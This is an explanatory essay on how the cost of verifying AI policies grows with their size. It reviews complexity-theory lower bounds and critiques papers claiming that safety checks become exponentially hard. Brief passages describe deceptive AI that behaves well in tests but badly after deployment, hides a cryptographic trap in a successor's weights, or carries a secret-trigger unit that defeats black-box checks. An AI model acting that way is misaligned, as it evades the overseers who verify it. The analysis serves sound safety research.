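# How the cost of verifying an AI policy grows with its size, and whether exponential growth can be proven

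## What it costs to check a policy, and what counts as proof of exponential growth

A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, or more generally inputs to outputs. Policies range from the simple rule in a thermostat to a very large neural network that steers a car. Verifying a policy means establishing that it meets a stated requirement in every situation it covers, including those nobody has tested. Chip designers do this routinely, and researchers have spent the past decade trying to do it for neural networks. The effort required is one of the main obstacles. Some papers on AI safety have claimed that this effort grows exponentially as AI systems become more capable, which would make the largest systems impossible to check in practice. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, provides exact terms for judging such a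 claim and a fairly short list of ways to prove one.

### Policies, specifications and verifiers

A *specification* is a precise statement of which outputs or behaviours a policy may produce. Some are much easier to write than others. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The rule "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is straightforward to express mathematically. A specification for the component that tells humans from other objects is harder to write, since it would have to define mathematically what a human looks like to a camera. The cost of verification only becomes a question once the specification has been written.

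A *verifier* is a procedure that takes a policy and a specification and decides whether the policy meets the specification. In the standard setup that Seshia and colleagues describe, it also takes a model of the policy's environment, and it answers yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the policy breaks the specification. Some tools also attach a *certificate* to a "yes", which is a proof that others can check. Verification is difficult largely because a "yes" must hold for every input, while a single bad input is enough to justify a "no".

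A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a policy that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it approves every policy that meets it. A program can instantly achieve soundness alone by rejecting every policy, or completeness alone by approving every policy. Many practical tools for neural networks are sound but deliberately incomplete. They compute an overestimate of the range of possible outputs and approve the network if even the overestimate stays within bounds. This is fast, but it rejects some networks that meet the specification. The hardness results in complexity theory mostly concern verifiers that are both sound and complete.

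The amount of work verification takes also depends on what the verifier can access. A *white-box* verifier can read the policy's weights or code, so it may be able to check a billion inputs with one line of algebra. A *black-box* verifier can only run the policy on inputs of its choice, and each run reveals the output for just one input.

Finally, a verifier may work with a *tolerance* ε, the fraction of inputs on which a policy may fail and still pass verification. Exact verification means ε = 0. If a policy has 2^50 possible inputs, even a tolerance of one in a million allows about 1.1 billion failures.

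### Growth in which size?

Computer scientists measure the complexity of a task by the number of simple operations it needs, as *Computational Complexity* (Mole, 2025) explains. "Growth" means how that number changes with the size of the thing being checked. This is harder to define for a policy because its size can be measured in several ways.

For example, a controller might read n yes/no sensors and open or shut a valve, with a specification that fixes whether the valve may open for each combination of readings. The obvious way to verify the controller is to run it on every combination. Each sensor doubles the number of combinations, so this takes 2^n runs.

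| Sensors (n) | Runs (2^n) | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 second |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 36 years |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 6 × 10^76 years |

Better hardware is of limited help. A computer a thousand times faster could handle ten more sensors in the same time. A million computers in parallel would finish the 50-sensor job in 19 minutes but would make no noticeable difference to the 300-sensor job.

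The verifier makes one run for each situation, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of situations. But it grows exponentially with the number of sensors, which is the length of an input in bits. The 50-sensor controller, for example, has 2^50 situations. The claim that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how size is measured.

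People who worry about large neural networks are usually thinking of the number of parameters or neurons, N. If the number of sensors stays at 20 while the network grows from a thousand parameters to a billion, the verifier still makes about a million runs. Each run takes time roughly proportional to N, so the total time grows linearly with N. It grows exponentially only if the number of inputs rises along with N.

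A network that takes real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so no verifier can try them all. But a network built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces, and a verifier can work through those. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the number of pieces. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most w neurons in each hidden layer, it grows no faster than w^((ℓ−1)d). For a two-layer network with three inputs, doubling w multiplies this bound by eight, adding one input multiplies it by w, and adding one layer multiplies it by w^3. The computation this method needs therefore grows polynomially with the network's width and exponentially with its depth or number of inputs.

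*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write a policy down. "Open the valve if more than half the sensors report yes" fits on one line for any number of sensors n, while a table of the same policy's outputs has 2^n rows. Computer scientists call the one-line version a *succinct description*. A cost proportional to the length of the table is at least exponential in the length of the succinct description.

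The number of time steps has a similar effect. A policy that acts T times, with one new yes/no reading before each action, can face 2^T different histories. T can also be written in few digits (a million takes 20 in binary), so a verifier that simply steps through one run of T steps takes time exponential in the number of digits of T.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Trying every input verifies the valve controller in 2^n runs. This number is an *upper bound*, meaning that some method needs at most that many runs. A *lower bound* means that every method, including those nobody has invented yet, needs at least a certain amount of effort on some policies of each size. Such lower bounds concern the *worst case*, the hardest policy of a given size, and typical policies may be far easier to verify.

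Proving that verification takes exponential time requires a lower bound on every possible method, because one slow method doesn't rule out a faster one. Suppose a controller with 300 sensors opens a valve when at least 150 of them report yes, and the specification forbids opening it when fewer than 100 do. Trying every combination takes 2^300 runs, but anyone who reads the rule can quickly confirm that the controller meets the specification, because 100 is less than 150.

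That case is a toy, but the same thing happens with problems that look serious. The standard example in complexity theory is 3-SAT, which asks about formulas such as

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄).

Each bracket is a *clause* with three entries, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the n yes/no variables makes every clause true. In this example, setting x₁ to no and x₂ to yes does. The obvious method tries all 2^n settings. If every clause has two entries instead of three, the problem is called 2-SAT. It also has 2^n settings, but a known algorithm solves it in time proportional to the length of the formula. Nobody has found a comparably fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

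### How 3-SAT turns into verification

Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a valve controller. The controller treats its n sensor readings as the values of the formula's variables and opens the valve exactly when every clause is true. It meets the specification "the valve never opens" exactly when no setting of the variables satisfies the formula. A sound and complete verifier for such controllers therefore solves 3-SAT.

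Computer scientists call such a translation a *reduction* from 3-SAT to verification. It shows that verifying controllers of this kind is at least as hard as 3-SAT, allowing for the time the translation takes and any increase in size. Here the controller is about as long as the formula, so a lower bound for 3-SAT applies to verification almost unchanged. If the translation had squared the size, a formula of size 100 would have become a controller of size 10,000, and a lower bound of 2^100 steps would be 2 raised to the *square root* of the controller's size. That bound still grows faster than any polynomial, but much more slowly than 2 raised to the controller's full size, which in this example would be 2^10,000.

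### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they need, measured against the length of the input.

P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as n^2 or n^10 steps. 2-SAT belongs here.

NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula. Every other problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT in polynomial time, which makes 3-SAT *NP-complete*. A problem is *NP-hard* if everything in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, whether or not it is in NP.

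coNP is the mirror image, in which every "no" has a short counterexample that is easy to check. "Is this formula false under every setting?" lies in coNP, and so does "does this controller keep the valve shut on every input?" Both are *coNP-complete*, among the hardest problems in the class. For an ordinary algorithm the difference from NP is slight, since a program that decides 3-SAT also decides the opposite question once somebody swaps its two answers.

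PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. 3-SAT is in PSPACE because a program can try the settings one after another and reuse the same memory. A version of 3-SAT that resembles a game is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The task is to decide whether there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, there is a value of x₃, and so on, that makes the formula true.

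EXP is the class of problems that can be solved in time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p. It includes 3-SAT, which can be solved by trying every setting of the variables. One of the hardest problems in EXP is deciding whether a given program halts within T steps, where T is written in binary. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and the corresponding hard problem is deciding whether a program halts within a memory limit written in binary.

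P lies inside NP and coNP, both of these lie inside PSPACE, PSPACE lies inside EXP, and EXP lies inside EXPSPACE. These inclusions alone don't show whether the classes differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* says the conjecture that P ≠ NP is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Nobody had proved it by late November 2026. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic published claimed proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), from the Czech technology site Root.cz, points out that proving VP ≠ VNP does not automatically settle whether P equals NP.

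### The hierarchy theorems

Some of the classes provably differ. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965, and a refinement followed a year later. For every reasonable time budget f(n), some problem can be solved in time f(n) · log f(n) but not in time growing strictly slower than f(n). The *space hierarchy theorem* is the equivalent for memory and doesn't need the logarithm. For every reasonable budget f(n), some problem can be solved within f(n) memory but not with memory growing strictly slower than f(n).

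The proof constructs a program D that takes the text of another program, runs that program on its own text until the budget runs out, and returns the opposite answer. Any program that finishes within the budget therefore disagrees with D when given its own text as input. D needs slightly more than the budget, because simulating a program takes longer than running it.

With a budget of 2^n, the theorem yields a problem in EXP that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so P and EXP differ. The corresponding argument for memory separates PSPACE from EXPSPACE. If every problem in EXP reduces to some verification problem, then every verifier for that problem needs time of at least about 2^(n^c) in the worst case, where the constant c > 0 depends on how much the reduction enlarges its inputs. If every problem in EXPSPACE reduces to the verification problem, the verifier needs exponential memory,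 and therefore exponential time, because a program can fill only a limited amount of memory in each step. None of these bounds depends on an unproved assumption. But nobody has shown that 3-SAT is EXP-hard, so the hierarchy theorems give no such bound for 3-SAT or for the valve controller built from it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, and what happened to it

For 3-SAT, researchers fell back on an assumption. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH:

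There is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time 2^(cn), even with an extra factor polynomial in the length of the formula.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would rule out only polynomial time. Impagliazzo, who helped propose ETH, put the chance that it was true at about 50%. It has still been useful, and hundreds of lower bounds depend on it.

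On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm for 3-SAT that contradicts ETH, and Anthropic independently announced another. AI models had found both. Both companies claim a running time of 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes ETH, but it eventually outgrows n^0.99 and every other fixed power of n below 1. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the steps. At the end of October, researchers had not yet independently verified the proofs, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relayed a report in WIRED. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) have since stated in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that ETH is false, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes more cautiously that the algorithms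 refute it "if the reported bounds hold".

Many results that rely on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues prove that the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, is equivalent to the statement that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)). (This ε is a small number in an exponent and has nothing to do with tolerance.) For example, with n = 300 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 283 instead of 300. The new algorithms are consistent with SH. Brunner and colleagues also show that the usual reductions from 3-SAT still work under SH, with an arbitrarily small constant loss in the exponent. So when a problem is known to take exponential time if ETH holds, it can often be shown to take very nearly exponential time if SH holds.

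Even if ETH is false, it also doesn't follow that every problem that looked hard has a fast algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several graph problems for which the new algorithms bring no known speed-up. Most of them require a connected solution, and the natural way to express connectedness in a formula takes about n log n variables, enough to outweigh the saving. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the saving to every problem in which a machine can guess an answer and check it in t steps, but the saving is relative to t. For a policy, t includes the time to run the policy on one input and inspect the output, so t may be far larger than n, the number of input bits. In that case, plain enumeration, at about 2^n · t steps, can still take fewer steps.

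The new algorithms also don't help at any size that could arise in practice. Using a simplified cost model, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this design gains on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe has fewer than 2^300 atoms. Bounds on growth describe what happens as sizes increase without limit, and by themselves they don't determine how hard any one policy is to check or how much computation the check takes.

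### Three strengths of result, and one thing that is not a proof

When a paper claims that verification is exponentially hard, the claim can rest on three quite different kinds of theorem.

| Result | What it assumes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential outright | Nothing | Verifiers faster than an exponential bound such as 2^(n^c), for some c > 0 |
| Exponential if ETH holds | ETH, or SH for the weaker version | Time 2^(cn) for small enough c; under SH, time 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
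| NP-hard or coNP-hard | P ≠ NP | Polynomial time only |

The results proved outright come from the hierarchy theorems or from counting the runs a black-box verifier must make. The bounds in the ETH row apply when the reduction from 3-SAT keeps the policy's size roughly proportional to the formula's, and are weaker otherwise.

"NP-hard" does not mean "exponential", even if P ≠ NP. Confusing the two is the most common mistake in reading the last row. P ≠ NP would not rule out an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in n^(log₂ n) steps. At n = 300, that is about 2 × 10^20 steps, which the largest supercomputers could finish in minutes, whereas trying every setting would take about 2 × 10^90.

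Researchers also time verifiers on policies of increasing size, and the curve often bends sharply upwards. These timings are useful evidence about one program on the policies it was tested on. They cannot establish a lower bound, because a lower bound must also hold for verifiers that nobody has written. They also don't reliably show how even a single algorithm behaves on much larger inputs. If the October algorithms are correct, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows more slowly than ETH allows, but no experiment could have shown this because the advantage appears only on inputs too large for any computer to ever store.

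## The claim that safety checks become exponentially harder as AI grows more capable

Yao (2025) states the claim more boldly than most in *The Alignment Trap*, writing that proving AI systems safe becomes exponentially harder as they get smarter, and that checking a powerful one could take longer than the age of the universe. The claim depends on two of the paper's many theorems. If both are right, developers will eventually need a guarantee that nobody can compute. The first theorem is about how much error society will tolerate from capable systems, and the second is about how hard it is to confirm that a system stays within that tolerance.

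### Why more capable systems would need a smaller tolerance

Yao starts from the *F-N curve*, which risk analysts use to set the highest acceptable frequency F of an accident that kills N people. A typical curve requires F · N^α ≤ k, where k is a constant and α is at least 1. With α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A more capable AI system could do more damage, so society would accept only a lower probability of catastrophe from it. Yao assumes that the probability of catastrophe never falls when the policy acts unsafely on a larger share of inputs, and concludes that the tolerance ε must approach zero as capability grows without limit.

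Any fixed tolerance above zero carries a fixed risk of catastrophe. As systems become more capable, the acceptable risk eventually drops below that fixed risk, which proves that no such tolerance stays good enough.

The proof works only if the acceptable risk goes to zero, which requires the potential damage to grow without limit. Suppose α = 1 and society accepts an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 years. On the same curve, society would accept an accident that kills all eight billion people once in 80 billion years. That limit is extremely strict, but the tolerance need not shrink further once a system is capable enough to kill everyone. (Counting the loss of future generations would make the limit stricter.) The proof also uses the same relation between error and risk for every system, so it does not account for safeguards outside the policy. For example, requiring a human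 to approve each dangerous action can reduce the risk of catastrophe without changing the policy.

The general direction is still plausible. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, fails about every 11.6 days. The rest of the argument depends on how fast the error tolerance has to shrink, which the proof doesn't establish.

### The theorem about checking

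Yao measures capability by *expressiveness*. An architecture has expressiveness EXP(m) if, for any set of m inputs, it can produce any pattern of yes/no outputs on them. (This is unrelated to the complexity class EXP.) For example, a type of network that can memorise any yes/no labelling of any 1,000 pictures has expressiveness EXP(1000). Yao assumes that m rises as systems become more capable in general.

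The central theorem is that, for policies with expressiveness EXP(m), checking whether the share of unsafe inputs is at most ε is coNP-complete for every ε below 2^−m. Yao proves this by reduction from TAUTOLOGY, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true under every setting of its variables. Given a formula with m variables, Yao constructs a policy that reads m bits, acts safely if they make the formula true and acts unsafely if they make it false. For example, "x₁ or not x₁" gives a policy that is always safe, while "x₁ or x₂" gives one that is unsafe on one of its four inputs. In general, the policy is always safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, and otherwise it is unsafe on at least one of the 2^m inputs, a share of at least 2^−m. Because TAUTOLOGY is coNP-complete, the check is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. To show that the check is also in coNP, Yao points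 out that a single unsafe input proves a policy unsafe.

This is nearly the same construction as the valve controller built from a 3-SAT formula, and it is sound for policies that can compute arbitrary formulas. The problems are in the parts Yao adds, which are the measure of capability, the range of tolerances, and the point at which checking is supposed to become hard. Yao reported that a computer check of the core theorems in Lean was still in progress.

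### Inputs are not input bits

The definition of EXP(m) guarantees that an architecture can produce any behaviour on m inputs. But the formula in the proof has m variables, so the policy built from it has 2^m inputs. When m = 30, the proof needs the right behaviour on about 1.07 billion inputs, so an architecture can have expressiveness EXP(30) and still be unable to compute the formula.

Yao makes the same slip in claiming that only one policy in 2^(2^m) is perfectly safe. There are only 2^m patterns of yes/no outputs on m inputs. The number 2^(2^m) is correct for m input *bits*.

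Repairing the theorem by requiring the architecture to be able to produce every possible behaviour on all 2^m inputs would make checking easy. An architecture that can produce 2^(2^m) behaviours needs at least 2^m bits of parameters to distinguish them. A verifier can therefore try every input in no more runs than the network has bits of parameters, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the network.

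A better repair lets m be the number of input bits and requires only that the architecture can compute every short formula on them. Neural networks can do this with a modest number of neurons, and there are rigorous reductions from 3-SAT to networks. The theorem then holds for perfect safety, but it is now a standard worst-case result about policies with many input bits, and capability no longer appears in it. A driving network may get much better at driving while its camera supplies the same number of bits. A language model that learns to handle longer documents does gain input bits, so capability and input size can rise together, but that is an assumption about how AI will develop and not part of the theorem.

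### Which tolerances the proof covers

Yao argues that the tolerances needed in aviation or medicine, such as 10^−9, fall within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. Yao calls the gap between the tolerances people can check (above about 0.01) and those they need (below about 10^−6) a "death valley".

But the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, and this limit halves with every added bit. The limit is about 1.9 × 10^−9 at m = 29 and about 9.3 × 10^−10 at m = 30, so a tolerance of 10^−9 is outside the proven range from m = 30 onward. As systems grow more complex, Yao's proof that checking is hard applies to a smaller range of tolerances, which is the reverse of what Yao concludes.

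| Input bits (m) | Is 10^−9 below 2^−m? | Failures allowed at 10^−9 | Time to try every input at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 0 | about 1 second |
| 29 | yes | 0 | about 9 minutes |
| 30 | no | 1 | about 18 minutes |
| 50 | no | about 1.1 million | about 36 years |
| 300 | no | about 2 × 10^81 | about 6 × 10^76 years |

If all 2^m inputs count equally, a tolerance below 2^−m is the same as zero tolerance, because even one failure would exceed it. The proof covers a tolerance of 10^−9 only when the policy has fewer than a billion inputs, and a program that tries a million inputs per second can check them all within 17 minutes.

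A stricter tolerance only raises the value of m at which it leaves the proven range. For example, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and may fail once a century has a tolerance of about 3 × 10^−13, which leaves the range at m = 42. To stay inside the range, society would have to at least halve the tolerance each time a policy gained one input bit, and the F-N curve gives no reason to expect that.

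Yao has a further theorem meant to close this gap. It states that, under certain conditions, an impossibility result for ε = 0 carries over to every ε above zero, in the sense that the policies within tolerance take up zero volume in parameter space. This can't be right, because at ε = 1 every policy is within tolerance. The proof reverses an inclusion by treating the policies that pass at a looser tolerance as a subset of those that pass at a stricter one.

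### What happens when some failures are allowed

The argument that the check lies in coNP also fails at practical tolerances. One unsafe input proves that a policy is not perfectly safe, but not that its failures exceed the tolerance. With 50 input bits and a tolerance of 10^−9, a policy may fail on 1,125,899 inputs, so a counterexample of Yao's kind would have to list 1,125,900 unsafe inputs. The length of that list roughly doubles with each additional bit.

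If some failures are allowed, the verifier has to determine whether their number exceeds a limit. Such questions belong to a complexity class called PP, which contains both NP and coNP and which most complexity theorists believe is larger than either. So "coNP-complete" probably understates how hard the exact check is in this case.

Adding one input bit to Yao's policy extends the hardness half of the proof to these tolerances. When this bit is 0, the policy follows the formula as before. When it is 1, the policy fails on a fixed block of inputs just large enough to use up the allowance. A formula with 50 variables now gives 2^51 inputs, so a tolerance of 10^−9 allows 2,251,799 failures, and the block contains exactly that many. The policy passes only if the formula adds no failures, which means the formula is a tautology. This works for every tolerance below one half and for any number of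 variables.

So the exact check is hard at a failure-rate limit of 10^−9, even for large systems. But the hard cases require the verifier to distinguish 2,251,799 failures from 2,251,800, a difference that is unlikely to matter to a regulator. If the verifier may give either answer when the failure rate is close to the limit, it can estimate the rate from random samples, and the number of samples it needs depends on the tolerance, not on m.

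### Where checking becomes hard

Yao also claims that checking suddenly becomes hard at a threshold of m = ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding up. The theorem doesn't define d, but elsewhere in the paper d is the number of parameters. According to Yao, checking takes polynomial time below the threshold and is as hard as breaking a cryptographic function from the threshold on. Another version of the paper puts the threshold at ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 and claims that checking becomes coNP-complete there.

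For a network with a million parameters, the threshold is 22 input bits, which have 4,194,304 combinations. Trying all of them takes about four seconds at a million runs a second. For a network of any size, the number of combinations at the threshold is at most eight times the number of parameters, so checking takes polynomial time there and no cryptographic function can make it harder.

Checking doesn't become coNP-complete soon after that either. If m grows as (log₂ d)^2, trying every input takes d^(log₂ d) runs, which is *quasi-polynomial* growth, faster than any polynomial but far slower than exponential growth in d. If the problem were coNP-complete at this rate, 3-SAT would also have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. That would refute even the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt, which is weaker than ETH and consistent with the October algorithms. The proof works when m grows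 as a fixed power of d, such as the square root. A million-parameter network would then read 1,000 bits instead of 22. There may be a threshold between these two rates, but the paper doesn't locate it.

### From coNP-complete to exponential

Even a fully repaired version of the theorem would rule out only polynomial-time checks, and only if P ≠ NP. Yao nevertheless treats coNP-completeness as proof that checking a complex AI system would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Proving that would require a lower bound on the time needed to check systems of a particular size, and coNP-completeness doesn't provide one for any size.

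Yao offers a separate argument for an explicitly exponential bound. It uses a *pseudorandom function*, which has a secret key and whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The policy acts catastrophically whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1. Yao claims that a verifier would need exponential effort to find such an input, and that no safety training that preserves the system's capabilities could remove this behavior. But the first bit is 1 on about half of all inputs, as Yao acknowledges. A verifier that tries 20 random inputs will fail to find a catastrophic one only about once in a million attempts.

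A trap triggered by one secret input would be much harder to find. A proof based on it would need an assumption about the strength of the cryptography. It would also need a different definition of cost. Yao defines the cost of checking a policy as the size of the smallest circuit that correctly reports whether that policy is safe. The right answer for any single policy is a fixed yes or no, so a tiny circuit that always outputs that answer is enough. A meaningful lower bound has to apply to a verifier that handles a whole family of policies.

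Some of Yao's other theorems are about finding safe policies rather than checking them. Yao argues that robustly safe networks have measure zero, so a randomly chosen network would have no chance of being safe. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, but a network that meets the safety requirement with room to spare stays safe under any sufficiently small change. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01, whereas none would be expected if safe policies had measure zero.

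### The argument that capable systems seek out edge cases

Yao argues that worst-case results matter for advanced AI, anticipating the objection that they are a poor guide to practice. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes time proportional to n^2 to sort n items in the worst case, yet programmers use it because it is usually fast. Yao replies that a capable AI system is a powerful optimiser, and if its goals differ from ours it will search for the unusual situations in which its constraints fail. It may also behave well in tests and badly after deployment. And if one failure could be catastrophic, good average behaviour gives little assurance of safety.

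This is a good argument for caring about rare failures. If something actively looks for the one bad input in a trillion, the share of bad inputs is a poor guide to how often the system will fail. But an exact verifier already has to cover the worst input to a given policy. The hardness theorem is about a different worst case, the worst policy for a given verifier, and a system does not become harder to verify just because it searches for bad inputs. For example, a valve controller with a simple rule remains easy to check even if a brilliant adversary chooses its sensor readings.

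Yao would need to show that capable systems tend to be policies that are hard to check. Deception could make them so, for example if a system designed its own successor and hid a cryptographic trap in the successor's weights. This possibility is worth taking seriously, but complexity theory can't establish what training and AI systems will produce.

### Agarwal's trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes a more careful impossibility argument. Its *trilemma* is that no verifier can be sound, complete and *tractable* (running in time polynomial in the size of the network's parameters) all at once. Any two are possible together. Exact solvers are not tractable, tools that overestimate the range of outputs are not complete, and a verifier that approves everything is not sound.

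Agarwal derives the trilemma from two barriers. One, the *semantic barrier*, is the hardness of verifying ReLU networks, shown in earlier work by Guy Katz and colleagues. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time verifier is both sound and complete for these networks. This result is correct and immediately implies the trilemma. For architectures that can run any computer program, Agarwal invokes Rice's theorem, which implies that no verifier, however long it runs, can always decide such questions. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not in this class because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

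Agarwal also points to the number of flat pieces in the function a ReLU network computes, which can grow exponentially with depth or with the number of inputs. This does not add a lower bound, because a verifier need not check each piece separately, just as an algorithm for 2-SAT need not try each of the 2^n settings of the variables.

The *statistical barrier* is meant to be independent of all this and to hold even if P = NP. A verifier that runs in polynomial time can test only polynomially many inputs. Agarwal assumes that, for any finite set of tests, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that behave identically on all of them. The verifier must then give both systems the same verdict, so it either approves the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

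The argument is flawed because the verifier has more than test results. In Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself as input. A white-box verifier can read the parameters, so it can distinguish two systems that agree on every test but have different weights.

In Agarwal's running example, a system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal compares a system with θ = 0.04 to one with θ = 0.06 and notes that only inputs between the two thresholds can tell them apart. But a white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, a check that is sound, complete and very fast.

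Even a black-box verifier does well in this example. If it tests x = 0.05 and approves the system when the output is 1, it never approves a misaligned system, and the only aligned system it rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that a verifier with n tests must reject an interval of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide, but does so by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its tests. In practice the verifier knows the specification and can test at the boundary.

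The claim that the two barriers are independent fails for the same reason. If P = NP, a sound and complete white-box verifier could decide in polynomial time whether a ReLU network meets a linear specification, despite the statistical barrier.

The argument can be repaired for black-box verifiers, which only run the policy. If a policy could misbehave on any single input and look normal everywhere else, such a verifier has to try every input. Yao similarly proves that for any finite set of audit tests, some policy passes them all but fails on an input outside the set. Neither result applies to a verifier that can analyse the weights.

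Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square. A fast, sound method called interval bound propagation certified up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Over the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. This is a limitation of that one method, although Agarwal takes it as confirmation of the statistical barrier. The 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 flat pieces, and the output on each piece is lowest at a corner, so an exact program could check them all almost instantly. The network also reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points. If any of its errors fell inside the square, a certificate for the whole square would have been false.

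### Whether a system can check its own reading of the rules

Some developers give a language model a written set of principles, often called a constitution, and rely on the model to interpret it. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) studies how hard it is for the model to verify that its interpretation is consistent.

The formal version has n ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and a list of constraints on which meanings can go together. The problem is to decide whether some choice of meanings satisfies every constraint. In Young's three-term example, "helpful" can mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, "honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. The constraints are that a system that does what users ask has to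 record conversations, and that a system that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests.

Young proves that this is NP-complete by turning the variables of a 3-SAT formula into terms and its clauses into constraints. The proof is correct, but the problem is just 3-SAT with new names. The self-reference in the title doesn't affect the difficulty, since an outside auditor would face exactly the same problem. A consistent reading also doesn't guarantee that the system will act on it, or that the developers intended it. In the example, five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and they give "helpful" different meanings. Young recognises this and proposes a stricter problem, in which all valid readings must give the safety-critical terms the same meaning, but only conjectures how hard it is.

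The example is small, but it would remain easy even with thousands of terms, because each constraint links only two terms, which makes the problem 2-SAT. Young suggests that developers write constitutions as chains of simple if-then rules, which a program can check by following each rule to its consequences. Both constraints in the example already have this form.

Young reads the theorem's lower bound as a minimum time for verification in the worst case, and concludes that a system that responds quickly to a complex question about its rules cannot have verified them completely. This doesn't follow, because NP-hardness sets no minimum number of seconds for any particular constitution. With 30 terms there are about a billion combinations, and a computer that checks a billion a second can try them all in about a second.

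Developers could also do much of the work in advance by searching for a consistent interpretation for weeks before release and storing it with the system. Confirming it later takes time proportional to the number of terms and constraints, as Young shows in proving that the problem is in NP. A user's prompt might introduce new ambiguous terms, which would require some of the search to happen while the user waits. Young may well be right that today's language models rely on approximations when they interpret their rules, but a fast answer is evidence of this only if someone has shown that the particular set of rules is hard to check.

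## Exponential growth proved without assumptions

Some verification problems provably require exponential resources, even if P = NP. Each proof depends on a feature of the setting, such as that the verifier cannot see inside the policy or that inputs can be arbitrarily long, and most of the proofs fail without that feature.

### A verifier that can only run the policy

A black-box verifier checks whether the valve controller with n sensors ever opens the valve by running it on one combination of readings after another. If the valve has stayed shut in every run and the verifier stops before trying all 2^n combinations, at least one combination x is untried. The runs so far fit both a controller that never opens the valve and one that opens it on x alone, so the verifier has to give both the same verdict. If it approves, it is not sound, because it would approve the controller that opens the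 valve on x. If it rejects, it is not complete, because it would reject the controller that never opens the valve. A sound and complete black-box verifier therefore needs all 2^n runs to approve a safe controller.

Computer scientists call this an *adversary argument*. An imagined opponent answers "shut" to every query and decides only at the end which controller the verifier was testing. Basing later queries on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is the same. Choosing queries at random helps very little. If the bad combination is equally likely to be anywhere, q different runs find it with probability q/2^n, so a 50% chance of finding it requires half of all possible runs. With 50 sensors and a million runs a second, that takes 18 years, compared with 36 for all the runs.

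The bad controller can be tiny, because a single ReLU unit can recognise one secret combination. The unit's weight is +1 for each sensor that reads yes in the secret and −1 for each sensor that reads no, and a constant brings the total on the secret to exactly 1. Any other combination gives a total of 0 or less, so the unit outputs 0. For 300 sensors, this takes 301 numbers. A black-box verifier needs about 2 × 10^90 runs to rule out such a unit, but a white-box verifier can read the secret from the signs of the 300 weights.

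This proof of hardness doesn't apply to a white-box verifier, which can tell the two controllers apart by their weights. But access to the weights doesn't by itself provide a fast method. A white-box verifier can also read the weights of the controller built from a 3-SAT formula, and nobody knows how to check that controller in polynomial time.

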